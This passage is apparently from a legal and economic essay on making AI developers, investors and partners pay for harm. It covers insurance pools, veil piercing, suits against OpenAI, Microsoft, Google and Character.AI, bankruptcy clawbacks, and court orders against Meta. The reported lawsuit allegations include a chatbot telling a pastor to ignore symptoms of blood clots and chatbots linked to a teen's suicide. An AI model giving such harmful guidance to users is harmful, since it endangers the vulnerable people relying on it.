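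A simpler rule than compulsory insurance would be to let only companies with enough capital sell dangerous products. Shavell's 2005 article *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* compares the two. A capital requirement keeps out careful small companies, even if their products do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance lets them in for a modest premium, if the insurer can tell that they are careful.

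Compulsory insurance would not work for a $50 billion catastrophe because no insurer sells that much coverage. Requiring it would amount to a ban on frontier AI. Governments would do better to pass any such ban openly, and those that don't want one need another source of money.

### A shared pool on the nuclear model

The American nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only a small part of what a serious reactor accident could cost, and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from liability for the rest. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since amended and extended, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

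Operators must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions could total roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has only promised to consider what else to do for the victims. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so the operators have never had to contribute.

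Under the Act, victims can collect even if the operator at fault goes bankrupt, and after a serious accident the operators give up most of their legal defences. The Act also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. They had other motives besides the pool, mainly the fear that another accident would shut down the whole industry.

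A pool could give AI companies a reason to require precautions of one another, if the contributions were large enough. Suppose the $5 billion developer has nine rivals, and each must contribute up to $1 billion after a catastrophe at any of the ten. If the developer takes the $100 million precaution, halving its 1% risk, its own expected loss falls by $25 million and each rival's expected contribution falls by $5 million. The ten companies save $70 million in total, which is $30 million less than the precaution costs. If the maximum contribution is $2 billion, they save $115 million, so they would do well to require the precaution of one another, or even to share its cost.

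The victims would collect $23 billion of the $50 billion, including $5 billion from the developer. Without the pool, they could collect at most the developer's $5 billion.

These gains depend on the rivals knowing what the developer is doing. Nuclear operators can let competitors inspect their plants because they mostly sell electricity in different places, and their reactors are similar and old. AI developers guard their methods, and agreements among them to slow down or impose precautions could break competition law unless Congress made an exception. An independent inspector who reported only pass or fail would avoid some of these problems, but the developers would still have to agree on what a safe model looks like, which they can't yet do.

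A badly designed pool could also weaken the incentive of the company at fault to prevent accidents. Under Price-Anderson, the operator that caused the accident contributes the same amount per reactor as every other operator, but it has also lost its reactor, and federal regulators watch it closely. An AI developer at fault might lose much less, so it should have to pay everything it has before its rivals pay anything, as the example assumes. Developers abroad, and companies that release a model's weights and then disappear, would be outside the pool.

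The cap on nuclear liability is a subsidy from whoever bears the rest of the loss, but there would have been no nuclear industry without it. AI developers are already building without a cap, so Congress has less reason to offer them one. Congress could require them to contribute to a compensation fund and hold the developer at fault liable for any loss the fund doesn't cover.

People go on buying electricity after a reactor accident, so the other nuclear operators can still pay their instalments into the shared pool. An AI catastrophe would probably drive customers and investors away from every developer just as the contributions fell due. A pool for AI would therefore have to collect much of the money in advance and hold it where the developers' other creditors can't reach it.

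## When investors, partners and lenders can be made to pay

When a company and its insurer run out of money, the people who financed it may still have plenty. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led the 2023 investment in Character.AI, manages tens of billions of dollars, while Character.AI's two bankruptcy sales would raise $44.7 million for everyone it owes. Limited liability normally prevents the families from collecting from the venture firm.

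Easterbrook and Fischel gave the standard economic defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). Someone who owns $1,000 of shares in each of fifty companies can't supervise any of them. If the companies' creditors could take her house, she would have to watch the managers and her fellow shareholders, because creditors would pursue whoever could pay. She would probably buy shares in one or two companies she knew well, or none. Limited liability lets people spread their savings widely and lets companies raise money from strangers.

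The defence is weaker when the creditor is an accident victim. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or ask the owner for a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi never agreed to take on the company's risk. It is also weaker when the shareholder is a large corporation that knows the business well. Courts have left several ways around the rule, most of which depend on what the financier did rather than how much it owns.

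### Piercing the corporate veil

A court that pierces the corporate veil makes an owner pay the company's debts. The claimant usually has to show that the company had no real existence separate from its owner, and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Judges look at whether the owner mixed the company's money with personal money, skipped formalities such as board meetings, or gave the company far too little capital for the risks it ran.

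Courts rarely hold a company's owners liable just because the company has too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York cab sued a man who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone didn't make the owner liable, and the pedestrian hadn't alleged that the owner ran the companies as an extension of his personal affairs.

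Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) surveyed about 1,600 American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The rate was 42% in contract disputes but 31% in tort cases, although tort victims couldn't protect themselves beforehand. Thompson found no case in which the shareholders of a publicly traded company had to pay.

The chances of veil piercing against an AI company's investors are even lower than 31%, because most of the cases involved a few people running a small business. Globes' *גוגל קנתה אותו במיליארדים, עכשיו החברה שלו פושטת רגל* (2026), an Israeli newspaper report, says Character.AI raised about $193 million. A company with that much capital from outside investors isn't a shell, even if it later goes bankrupt. Veil piercing would be more useful against a developer that put its riskiest agents into an underfunded subsidiary and ran both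 companies from one bank account.

### Liability for one's own part in a decision

Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs. If the sole shareholder of a delivery company runs someone over in the company van, he is personally liable because he was driving.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle to a parent company in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A subsidiary had polluted the ground around a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, and the federal government wanted the parent to pay for the clean-up. The Court held unanimously that owning and supervising the subsidiary did not by itself make the parent liable. The parent would be liable only if a court could pierce the corporate veil or if the parent's own people had managed or directed the plant's operations relating to pollution.

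The Court said that approving a subsidiary's budget and monitoring its results are normal for an owner. Judges presume that an executive who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when he makes its decisions. The Court sent the case back partly because a parent-company employee with no post at the subsidiary had played a large role in the subsidiary's environmental affairs.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but some state courts reason similarly about torts. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed the parent company's budget cuts. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the parent could be liable if it had imposed the budget strategy and specifically directed how the subsidiary carried it out, in disregard of the subsidiary's interests, but not for budgetary mismanagement alone.

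### The unnamed investors in OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents are suing ten "John Doe Investors" who they allege "directed or pressured" OpenAI to release GPT-4o early, knowing that the company would have to cut its safety testing short. The lawyers in *Winters v. OpenAI* repeat the allegation almost word for word. Their client, a pastor, says ChatGPT told him to stay in a recliner and not to worry about a pain in his groin, hours before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him.

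California lets plaintiffs sue a defendant under a made-up name and fill in the real one later. The Raines sued in August 2025, so they have until August 2028 to identify the investors and serve them with the complaint, even though the ordinary deadline for a wrongful death suit passes in April 2027. Using the placeholder takes them almost no effort, and it gives their lawyers a reason to ask for OpenAI's correspondence with its investors.

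The plaintiffs cite no meeting, message or vote to support this allegation. They would need something like an email in which an investor acknowledged that OpenAI was skipping tests and urged it to go ahead anyway. Asking when a product will launch, or threatening to put money into a rival, is normal behavior for an owner. Few investors are likely to have known about the skipped tests. In 2024 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and the investors had rights to profits but no votes.

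The Raines would also have to fit the evidence to one of their claims. Strict product liability covers companies that make or sell a product, and investors do neither. None of the seven claims is for aiding and abetting. That leaves negligence, and the judge would have to decide that an investor who pushed for an early release owed a duty of care to the product's users.

### Microsoft's part in the 2024 release

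Microsoft was much more involved in OpenAI than an ordinary investor. According to the complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI*, it invested $1 billion in 2019, committed another $10 billion in 2023, and exclusively supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI used to build and run GPT-4o. By late 2025 it held a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. Winters nevertheless didn't name Microsoft as a defendant.

The estate of Suzanne Adams sued both OpenAI and Microsoft. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that this was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving OpenAI's 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". It says OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week to launch a day before Google.

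This allegation is more specific than the one against the unnamed investors, and easier to check. The two companies had a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models, and when GPT-4o came out, Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. If the records show that Microsoft's reviewers knew how short the tests had been and approved the release, the estate can argue that Microsoft took part in the decision. If the reviewers only received a summary saying the tests had gone well, the claim is weak. No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's role.

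The estate's best precedent may be a breast implant case, *Dow Chemical v. Mahlum* (1998). Dow Chemical owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone implants and went bankrupt in 1995. Nevada's Supreme Court upheld about $4 million in compensation against Dow Chemical but threw out the punitive damages. It held Dow Chemical liable without piercing the veil, under the rule that a company that takes on a safety task for someone else must do it carefully. The rule applied because Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicone for Dow Corning. Courts in some other states rejected similar claims against Dow Chemical.

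Under the *Mahlum* rule, a partner takes on more legal risk by reviewing a model's safety than by never asking about it, because it can be held liable for a bad review. A court could reduce this disincentive by holding partners liable only for approving a release they knew was badly tested, not for honest mistakes in a review.

### Helping the wrongdoer or supplying a part

A financier that took no part in a decision may still be liable for aiding and abetting a tort. The usual American rule requires that it knew someone was committing the tort and gave substantial help. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable for a murder that her partner committed during a burglary. She had handled the paperwork and accounts for his stolen goods for years, and the court inferred that she knew he was committing some kind of property crime.

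Selling an ordinary service to a wrongdoer is seldom enough to make a company liable for aiding the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to keep the group off their platforms. The companies had treated the group like any other user. The case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the Court relied on *Halberstam*, and state judges may find its reasoning persuasive. Most venture funds could use a similar defence, because they invest without knowing that any particular user is in danger.

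Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, accusing Google of aiding and abetting and of supplying a dangerous component. Google said it had only a licensing agreement and had not designed or managed the Character.AI app, according to The Tech Portal's *DOJ probes Google's Character.AI Deal for antitrust concerns* (2025). Judge Conway let both claims proceed.

Conway found two allegations sufficient at that stage to support the aiding and abetting claim. Garcia alleged that Google knew the dangers because its own researchers had studied them in an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, and that Google supplied the cloud computing Character.AI needed to run its models. The cloud computing allegation would probably be too weak alone, since Google sells cloud computing to thousands of companies.

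The component claim rests on a different rule. A company that sells a sound part isn't normally liable when someone else builds a dangerous product with it, but it can be if it takes a substantial part in fitting the part into the product and the combination causes the danger. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the families' argument that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the underlying technology at Google. They left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot. That history suggests that Google knew about the risks but chose not to take them itself.

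A jury would have needed proof of what Google did after 2021. In written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the Texas mother who brought the second suit against Character.AI said Google had "knowingly aided" the product's development. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so it is unknown whether discovery would have supported her claim. The filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it.

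The founders were easier targets in principle. Company officers are personally liable for torts they take part in, so a plaintiff need not pierce the corporate veil, and Shazeer and De Freitas had designed the product. They objected that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway let Garcia gather evidence on that point. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*, the Kentucky Attorney General also sued both men personally in a Kentucky court, where they can raise the same objection. A plaintiff can avoid the problem by suing founders in the state where they live.

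### Lenders

Lenders are the hardest financiers to hold liable, because they normally have no say in what the borrower makes. The main exception is a lender that takes control of the business. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Cargill had financed a small grain company, reviewed its spending, and insisted on approving major decisions. When the grain company collapsed owing farmers about $2 million, the Minnesota Supreme Court made Cargill pay, finding that the grain company had in effect become Cargill's agent.

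The *Cargill* decision concerned unpaid debts, but a principal is also liable for many of its agent's torts. Courts have rarely extended *Cargill* to lenders that merely protect their loans. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender might owe clean-up costs if it could influence how a borrower handled its waste. Congress responded in 1996 by protecting lenders that don't participate in management.

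A bank that finances a data centre can require safety audits and insurance with little risk of liability. That risk rises if the developer defaults and the bank starts deciding which models to release.

Lenders with security over a developer's property also reduce what victims collect, because they are paid first. In *Limited Liability, Tort Victims, and Creditors* (1991), David Leebron argued for paying tort victims before lenders. Lenders would then have to consider the borrower's accident risk when they set the interest rate, and could refuse to lend until the borrower bought insurance.

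### The money Google paid in 2024

Investors who were paid before a bankruptcy may have to give the money back. Character.AI is an obvious case to examine, because its early investors sold their shares at a profit two years before it went bankrupt.

On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that Google would license its technology and hire its founders and some of their researchers. Reports differ on the price. Nolan gives $2.7 billion for the whole deal. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) describes a $2 billion licensing fee meant to help buy out early investors. Verdict's *US DOJ probing Google over Character.AI deal* (2025) reports that the deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because $2.5 billion is what the company's shares were valued at, while the other two are estimates of what Google paid.

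Investors put $150 million into the company in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. If they held 15% of it, they would have received about $375 million at the 2024 price. The founders would have received much more.

Google and Character.AI considered an ordinary takeover but decided that regulators would probably block it, according to OODA Loop. The choice mattered to the families because in a merger Google would have taken on Character.AI's debts, including any owed to Garcia, whose son had died that February. Under the licence, those debts stayed with Character.AI while most of the money left the company. A court can sometimes treat a deal as a merger even when it is not formally one, but it usually looks at whether the sellers became shareholders of the buyer, and these sellers took cash. In 2024, Amazon had made a similar deal with the start-up Adept for about $330 million, and Microsoft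 with Inflection for about $650 million.

A bankrupt company can recover a past payment if it made the payment to cheat its creditors. It can also recover a payment without proving bad intent if it received too little in return and the payment left it insolvent or with unreasonably little capital. Whether these rules cover the 2024 payments depends first on whose money was used. Google says it has no ownership stake in Character.AI, which suggests Character.AI bought back the shares with Google's fee. If so, Character.AI spent its own money and received its own shares, which courts often consider worthless to creditors.

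Timing is the next obstacle, because federal bankruptcy law reaches back only two years from the filing. Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The deal took place ten weeks before that two-year period began, so the federal rule could reach only instalments that Character.AI paid after 12 October 2024.

Most states, including California and Delaware, allow four years. A bankrupt company can use a state's rule if at least one unpaid creditor could have used it. Garcia's claim arose before the deal, so she would qualify if Character.AI still owes her money under the settlement. Under this rule, the bankrupt company has until October 2028 to sue, provided the bankruptcy is still open. Separately, Delaware's corporate law makes directors liable for six years if they approve a buyback the company can't legally afford.

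The investors would have two good defences. Character.AI survived for 26 months after the deal, and courts often take survival for a year or more as a sign that a company had enough capital. It also probably kept a good deal of money or raised more, because losing $8 million a month would have used up more than $200 million over that time. The creditors could reply that the deal removed the founders from a business that was already spending more than twice its revenue on computing, and that the company had barely begun to count what it might owe injured teenagers.

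The other defence is an exemption that Congress created to protect financial markets. It covers many payments for shares that pass through banks or similar institutions. It defeats claims under the states' longer time limits, leaving only claims for deliberate fraud within the federal two-year limit. If a judge applied it to the 2024 buyback, the outcome would depend on the ten weeks. Courts disagree about how far the exemption extends.

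No suit to recover the 2024 money had been publicly reported by early December 2026. *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms* (Zigterman, 2026) reports that the official committee of unsecured creditors subpoenaed Character.AI's former chief executive, who now works for Disney. The subpoena's timing suggests that the committee was interested mainly in the sale. If the company declined to sue its former investors, the committee could ask the judge for permission to sue them itself.

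A claim to recover the money might be worth trying. Character.AI put its total liabilities at no more than $100 million, so if the recipients returned 4% of the $2.5 billion they received, every creditor could be paid in full. The creditors should also check that the legal claims Disney is buying don't include this one.

### What a bankruptcy court can't release

Wealthy owners often offer to contribute to a company's bankruptcy settlement if the court will protect them from lawsuits. The Supreme Court limited these deals in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and the Sackler family, which owned it, took about $11 billion out of the company in the decade or so before it went bankrupt. The family offered up to $6 billion in return for an order ending the opioid claims against them, including claims by people who hadn't agreed to the deal.

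By five votes to four, the Court held that a Chapter 11 plan can't take away people's claims against someone who isn't bankrupt unless those people consent. The dissenters warned that the settlement would collapse and victims would get less. Instead, the family agreed to pay at least about $6.5 billion under a new plan, which a judge approved in November 2025. It releases them only from the claims of people who agree. This is one case, and the family was unusually rich. Defendants with less money might have refused to settle.

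The ruling means Character.AI's plan can't release Google, the founders or the early investors from a family's own claims unless that family agrees. This matters most to people who haven't settled. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*, a law firm's page for prospective clients, mentions a suit filed on 13 August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy froze claims against the company.

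*Purdue* doesn't protect creditors in the same way when the claim belongs to the company. The right to recover the 2024 payments is part of Character.AI's estate, so the company could settle with the investors and end that claim for everyone if the judge approved the settlement amount.

*Purdue* also did not decide what protection a court can give to someone who buys the company's assets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's original contract required a court to find that the buyer wasn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. If the app hurt someone else after the sale, limited liability would protect the new owner's backers.

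### Paying through the share price

Investors pay indirectly whenever a company they own shares in pays damages. If Meta pays the states the full $17.1 billion it agreed to, an investor with 1% of the shares bears about $171 million of the loss. As long as the company has enough money to pay, no court has to pierce the corporate veil for investors to bear this loss.

Lawsuits can also make a company hard to sell. The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) reports that Character.AI's investment banker approached 28 possible partners or buyers before the bankruptcy. The candidates liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and regulators' investigations put them off. The remaining shareholders bore the loss, while the investors bought out in 2024 had already made their profit. A venture fund that plans to sell within a few years worries about harm the next buyer will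 notice, not about what happens later.

Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk from them. They have to prove that it made a false or misleading statement, knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A company that describes its dangers accurately is therefore unlikely to be liable. Any payment comes from the company or its insurers, so current shareholders largely compensate people who bought shares while the risk was hidden. Injured users get nothing from these suits.

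The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. If the prospectus is misleading, the company generally owes buyers their losses even if the mistake was innocent. The banks that manage the sale can also be liable unless they prove they investigated with reasonable care. Banks handling Anthropic's planned share sale therefore have a financial reason to check what the company says about safety, though any damages would go to investors, not to people harmed by its models.

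A derivative suit, in which shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, brings money into the company, where injured people might collect it. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of ignoring safety, and insurers paid the company $237.5 million in a settlement. The shareholders had to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to monitor a central risk. Directors of a frontier developer would be vulnerable if they never discussed safety, but most boards have safety committees and keep minutes, which could serve as evidence that they made an effort.

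Before they hand over any money, investors can demand safety tests and insurance, or make each instalment depend on an outside audit. *Bestfoods* gives them no reason to avoid this, since owners ordinarily set conditions and check the results. But investors would set such conditions only if they expected to lose money from the harm, and limited liability removes most of that expectation in a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

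### Making shareholders owe the rest

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for torts while keeping it for contracts. Each shareholder would owe a share of the damages the company couldn't pay, in proportion to their shareholding. If a developer worth $5 billion caused $50 billion of harm, $45 billion would be left unpaid, and a 10% holder would owe $4.5 billion on top of losing the investment. Shareholders wouldn't have to cover each other's portions, so investors wouldn't need to worry about how rich the others were.

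The table uses the earlier example of a developer that could spend $100 million to halve a 1% risk of $50 billion in harm. It assumes strict liability.

| Rule for shareholders | Most that victims could collect | Expected saving from the precaution | Takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| Shareholders owe up to as much again as their shares are worth | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
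| Pro rata, with a third of the unpaid $45 billion collected | $20 billion | $100 million | Breaks even |
| Pro rata, with everything collected | $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |

The second rule resembles one that applied to most American bank shareholders until the 1930s. Macey and Miller (1992), in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, concluded that the bank rule had protected depositors well, but the second rule would be too weak for this developer. Under pro rata liability, the owners would pay for the precaution if courts could collect more than a third of what they owed.

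The best evidence that protecting owners from liability affects how much harm a company does comes from the aftermath of the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling. Before it, federal courts in some regions had held parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution more readily than courts elsewhere. The ruling imposed one standard, which gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little in the others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the toxic emissions that plants in the two sets of regions reported to the Environmental Protection Agency before and after the ruling.

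Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their emissions by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries. Akey and Appel attribute the increase to lower spending on pollution control, since production didn't appear to grow. The comparison is fairly convincing because the Court, not the companies, chose the timing of the change, although other changes in the same regions could have affected emissions.

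The finding applies only partly to AI. A parent company can order a subsidiary to buy a filter, but a pension fund that owns 0.1% of an AI developer has no such control. The study also measured routine pollution that plants have to report, so it provides little evidence about one-off disasters that managers may not believe will happen. The finding gives more support to holding a developer's large corporate partners liable than to pursuing every shareholder.

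The most obvious difficulty with Hansmann and Kraakman's plan is its effect on small shareholders. Someone with $10,000 of shares in the $5 billion developer would owe $90,000 after the catastrophe. Legislators could exempt anyone who owns less than 1% of the company. If larger holders owned 60% of it, they would still owe $27 billion, well above the third that the precaution requires. But investors would have a reason to split their holdings into stakes just below 1%, so the law would have to add together stakes under common control.

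Capital would also cost more. Even after the precaution, shareholders would face a 0.5% chance of owing $45 billion, an expected cost of $225 million. That is 4.5% of the company's value, and investors would want a higher return to match. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that strangers already bear this cost, so it would only be shifting to shareholders. But that argument leaves out the extra return investors would want for the small chance of ruin, and some useful companies might never find backers.

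History suggests that markets can cope with milder forms of shareholder liability. Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for their proportion of a company's debts, and Mark Weinstein found no clear effect on share prices when the state abolished the rule. However, the debts were mostly ordinary ones, and investors at the time were not pricing in the risk of a disaster such as a pandemic.

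Evasion is probably the most serious objection. In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would move to owners from whom courts couldn't collect, such as foreigners and shell companies. Investors could also replace shares with loans or rights to a portion of the profits, as OpenAI's early investors did for other reasons. To stop last-minute sales, Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first knew that claims were likely, if that came before the claims were made. That rule doesn't help if a shell company owned the shares from the start.

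These rules would be very hard to enforce against AI investors, because some of the largest are funds owned by foreign governments, and venture funds have investors with limited liability. A state could reduce the problem by requiring anyone who buys more than, say, 10% of a frontier developer to prove that they could pay their portion of a large judgment, or to insure against it. Such investors are few and their names are usually known. They can also bargain for safety tests before investing, which a person with $10,000 of shares can't do.

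## Using settlements and court orders to change the product

Damages take money from a company, and occasionally from its owners, but leave it free to keep selling the same product. If a chatbot earns more than the claims against it cost, the developer may decide to pay the claims and change nothing. People who want the product to change need a court order or an enforceable agreement.

### What judges can order

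The table simplifies the main tools, since the details vary by state.

| Tool | What the judge must find | If the company disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction after a trial | The company broke the law, money wouldn't repair the harm, and the order would do more good than damage | Contempt of court |
| Abatement order, which makes a company end a public nuisance | The nuisance exists or is highly probable, and the company is a substantial cause | Contempt of court |
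| Consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into an order | The agreed terms are fair, reasonable and lawful | Contempt of court |
| Private settlement | Usually nothing, unless a claimant is a child | The other side must sue for breach of contract |

If a company disobeys a court order, a judge can hold it in contempt and fine it daily, in growing amounts, until it complies. In April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard the states' case against Meta, found Apple in contempt for evading her order to let app makers steer customers to other ways of paying. But courts generally require clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a clear order, so an order to "act responsibly" would be too vague to enforce.

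Consumer protection statutes often let a state win an injunction without showing that money couldn't repair the harm, so states can get orders more easily than families can.

A company that signs a consent decree usually admits no wrongdoing, but breaking the decree is an offence in itself. Facebook accepted a similar FTC order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

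Few judges have the staff to inspect software, so a decree may require the company to pay an independent auditor. The parties can also agree to terms a judge could not impose, such as a payment that depends on what the company's rivals do. A court has no power over companies that aren't in the case.

### New Mexico's judgment against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators had posed as a teenager on its platforms. The judge split the trial in two, and in March 2026 the jury in the first part found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram, committing 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection statute. According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count the under-18s who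 used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The jurors imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Counting misled teenagers avoids the dispute over whether one advertisement is one violation or thousands.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part in May, without a jury, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, reasoning that the platforms were the factory and the pollution was the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

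A nuisance claim makes causation much easier to prove than an injury claim does. The state's expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A family relying on that figure alone would lose an injury claim, because it would have to show a probability above 50%. The state only had to show that Meta contributed substantially to a problem affecting the community, without identifying which children belonged to the 21%.

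Ward's estimate rests largely on a 2023 survey of students. The estimate covers all social media, so Meta's contribution would be smaller. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Meta's experts argued that the research doesn't establish causation, but Biedscheid thought the experts had looked at too narrow a range of evidence.

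On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the penalty, for a total of $942 million. Of the fund, $420 million is for treating children, and most of the rest is for screening them. He found no New Mexico precedent for such a fund and relied partly on the California lead paint case. The state had asked for 15 years of spending. He allowed five, because an abatement order can cover only harm that exists now or is highly probable, and he cut the sum again because other companies had contributed to the harm. He also refused to include money for new clinics.

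The order also requires Meta to ask New Mexico users it believes are under 13 for proof of age, and to mark their accounts for deletion if they don't supply it within 30 days. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger, and a person must review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* adds that the order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month and requires warnings on the platforms.

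Biedscheid also ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its AI chatbots and New Mexico minors. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet claimed to be surprised that they didn't use the chatbots as instructed. He concluded that Meta should have expected the misuse. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, but plaintiffs can cite it when OpenAI argues that a teenager broke its terms of use.

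The order's requirement that Meta "prevent" romantic conversations with teenagers is hard to meet fully because chatbots' replies vary. Suppose New Mexico teenagers try to start such conversations 100,000 times a year, and Meta's safeguards stop 99.9% of the attempts. Meta would still break the order 100 times. Judges often excuse a few breaches by a company that took every reasonable step, so the parties might end up arguing about reasonable care, as they would in a negligence case. An order that set a maximum failure rate and a method of testing would be easier to enforce.

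Although Biedscheid found infinite scroll and autoplay harmful, he declined to change them, partly because an order that affected how content appears might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. He held that Section 230 didn't block the state's claim, because the claim concerned Meta's designs and not what users post. A defence that fails to end a case can therefore still limit the remedy. He also worried that strict rules for one company would send teenagers to its rivals, and thought industry-wide rules should come from legislators and regulators. He called Meta's own proposals for age checks "far from ideal or sufficient" but adopted them because federal children's privacy law restricts the data that stricter checks would need.

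In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta might withdraw from New Mexico if it couldn't agree on workable terms with Torrez, who called the threat a "PR stunt". Biedscheid said he had to avoid making the platforms uncompetitive. A small state has limited leverage over a global company, although a company that leaves loses its users there.

Meta must file a public progress report with the court every six months for five years. The company has said it will appeal. If it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, so it can't use up the time by litigating. But PBS reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures.

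### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with most of the other states on 26 August 2026, eight days after their trial began in Oakland. Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a consent judgment on the day the parties submitted it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). She had supervised the litigation for years, so she could quickly judge whether the terms were fair.

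Meta has six months from that date to change its products for users aged 13 to 17. It must lock them out after two hours a day unless a parent overrides the limit, block them from midnight to 6 a.m., mute notifications during school hours, and interrupt continuous scrolling every 15 minutes. It must also hide like counts, remove cosmetic surgery filters, and try to identify underage users who enter a false birth date.

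The daily limit comes to about 60 hours a month, stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90. By agreeing to it, Meta gave up the constitutional objections it could have raised if a judge had imposed it.

Reports of the total differ. PPC Land found a maximum of $17.2 billion in the exhibits to the judgment, and CBS News reported $17.1 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) rounds the figure down. National Law Review adds a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas, for a total of about $18 billion. According to Scientific American, Meta divides the $18 billion into $12.7 billion that it will pay regardless and $5.3 billion that depends on its rivals. If the $12.7 billion includes the Texas money, as seems likely, the totals agree to within about $200 million once Texas is counted in each.

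Texas probably also explains why sources count the signatories differently. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which matches the 51 attorneys general in the California Attorney General's announcement. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, counts 52. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida rejected the deal as too small.

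Meta owes the conditional 30% only if YouTube and TikTok adopt one-hour daily limits, night-time restrictions and age checks, and match the $5.3 billion. Some accounts also include Snapchat. Meta's own limits would then tighten as well. Meta would pay more if its rivals followed, but it would also lose fewer teenagers to them, which was one of Biedscheid's worries. The states would gain at least $10.6 billion if the rivals joined, so they have a strong reason to press them. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, saying the protections would be truly effective only if they did.

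The rivals will decide mostly based on what they expect to lose in court. If TikTok thinks it has a one in five chance of losing a $20 billion case, its expected loss is $4 billion, and matching Meta's payment would cost more than that even before counting lost advertising revenue. Letting rivals that join early make a smaller matching payment might have been a better incentive.

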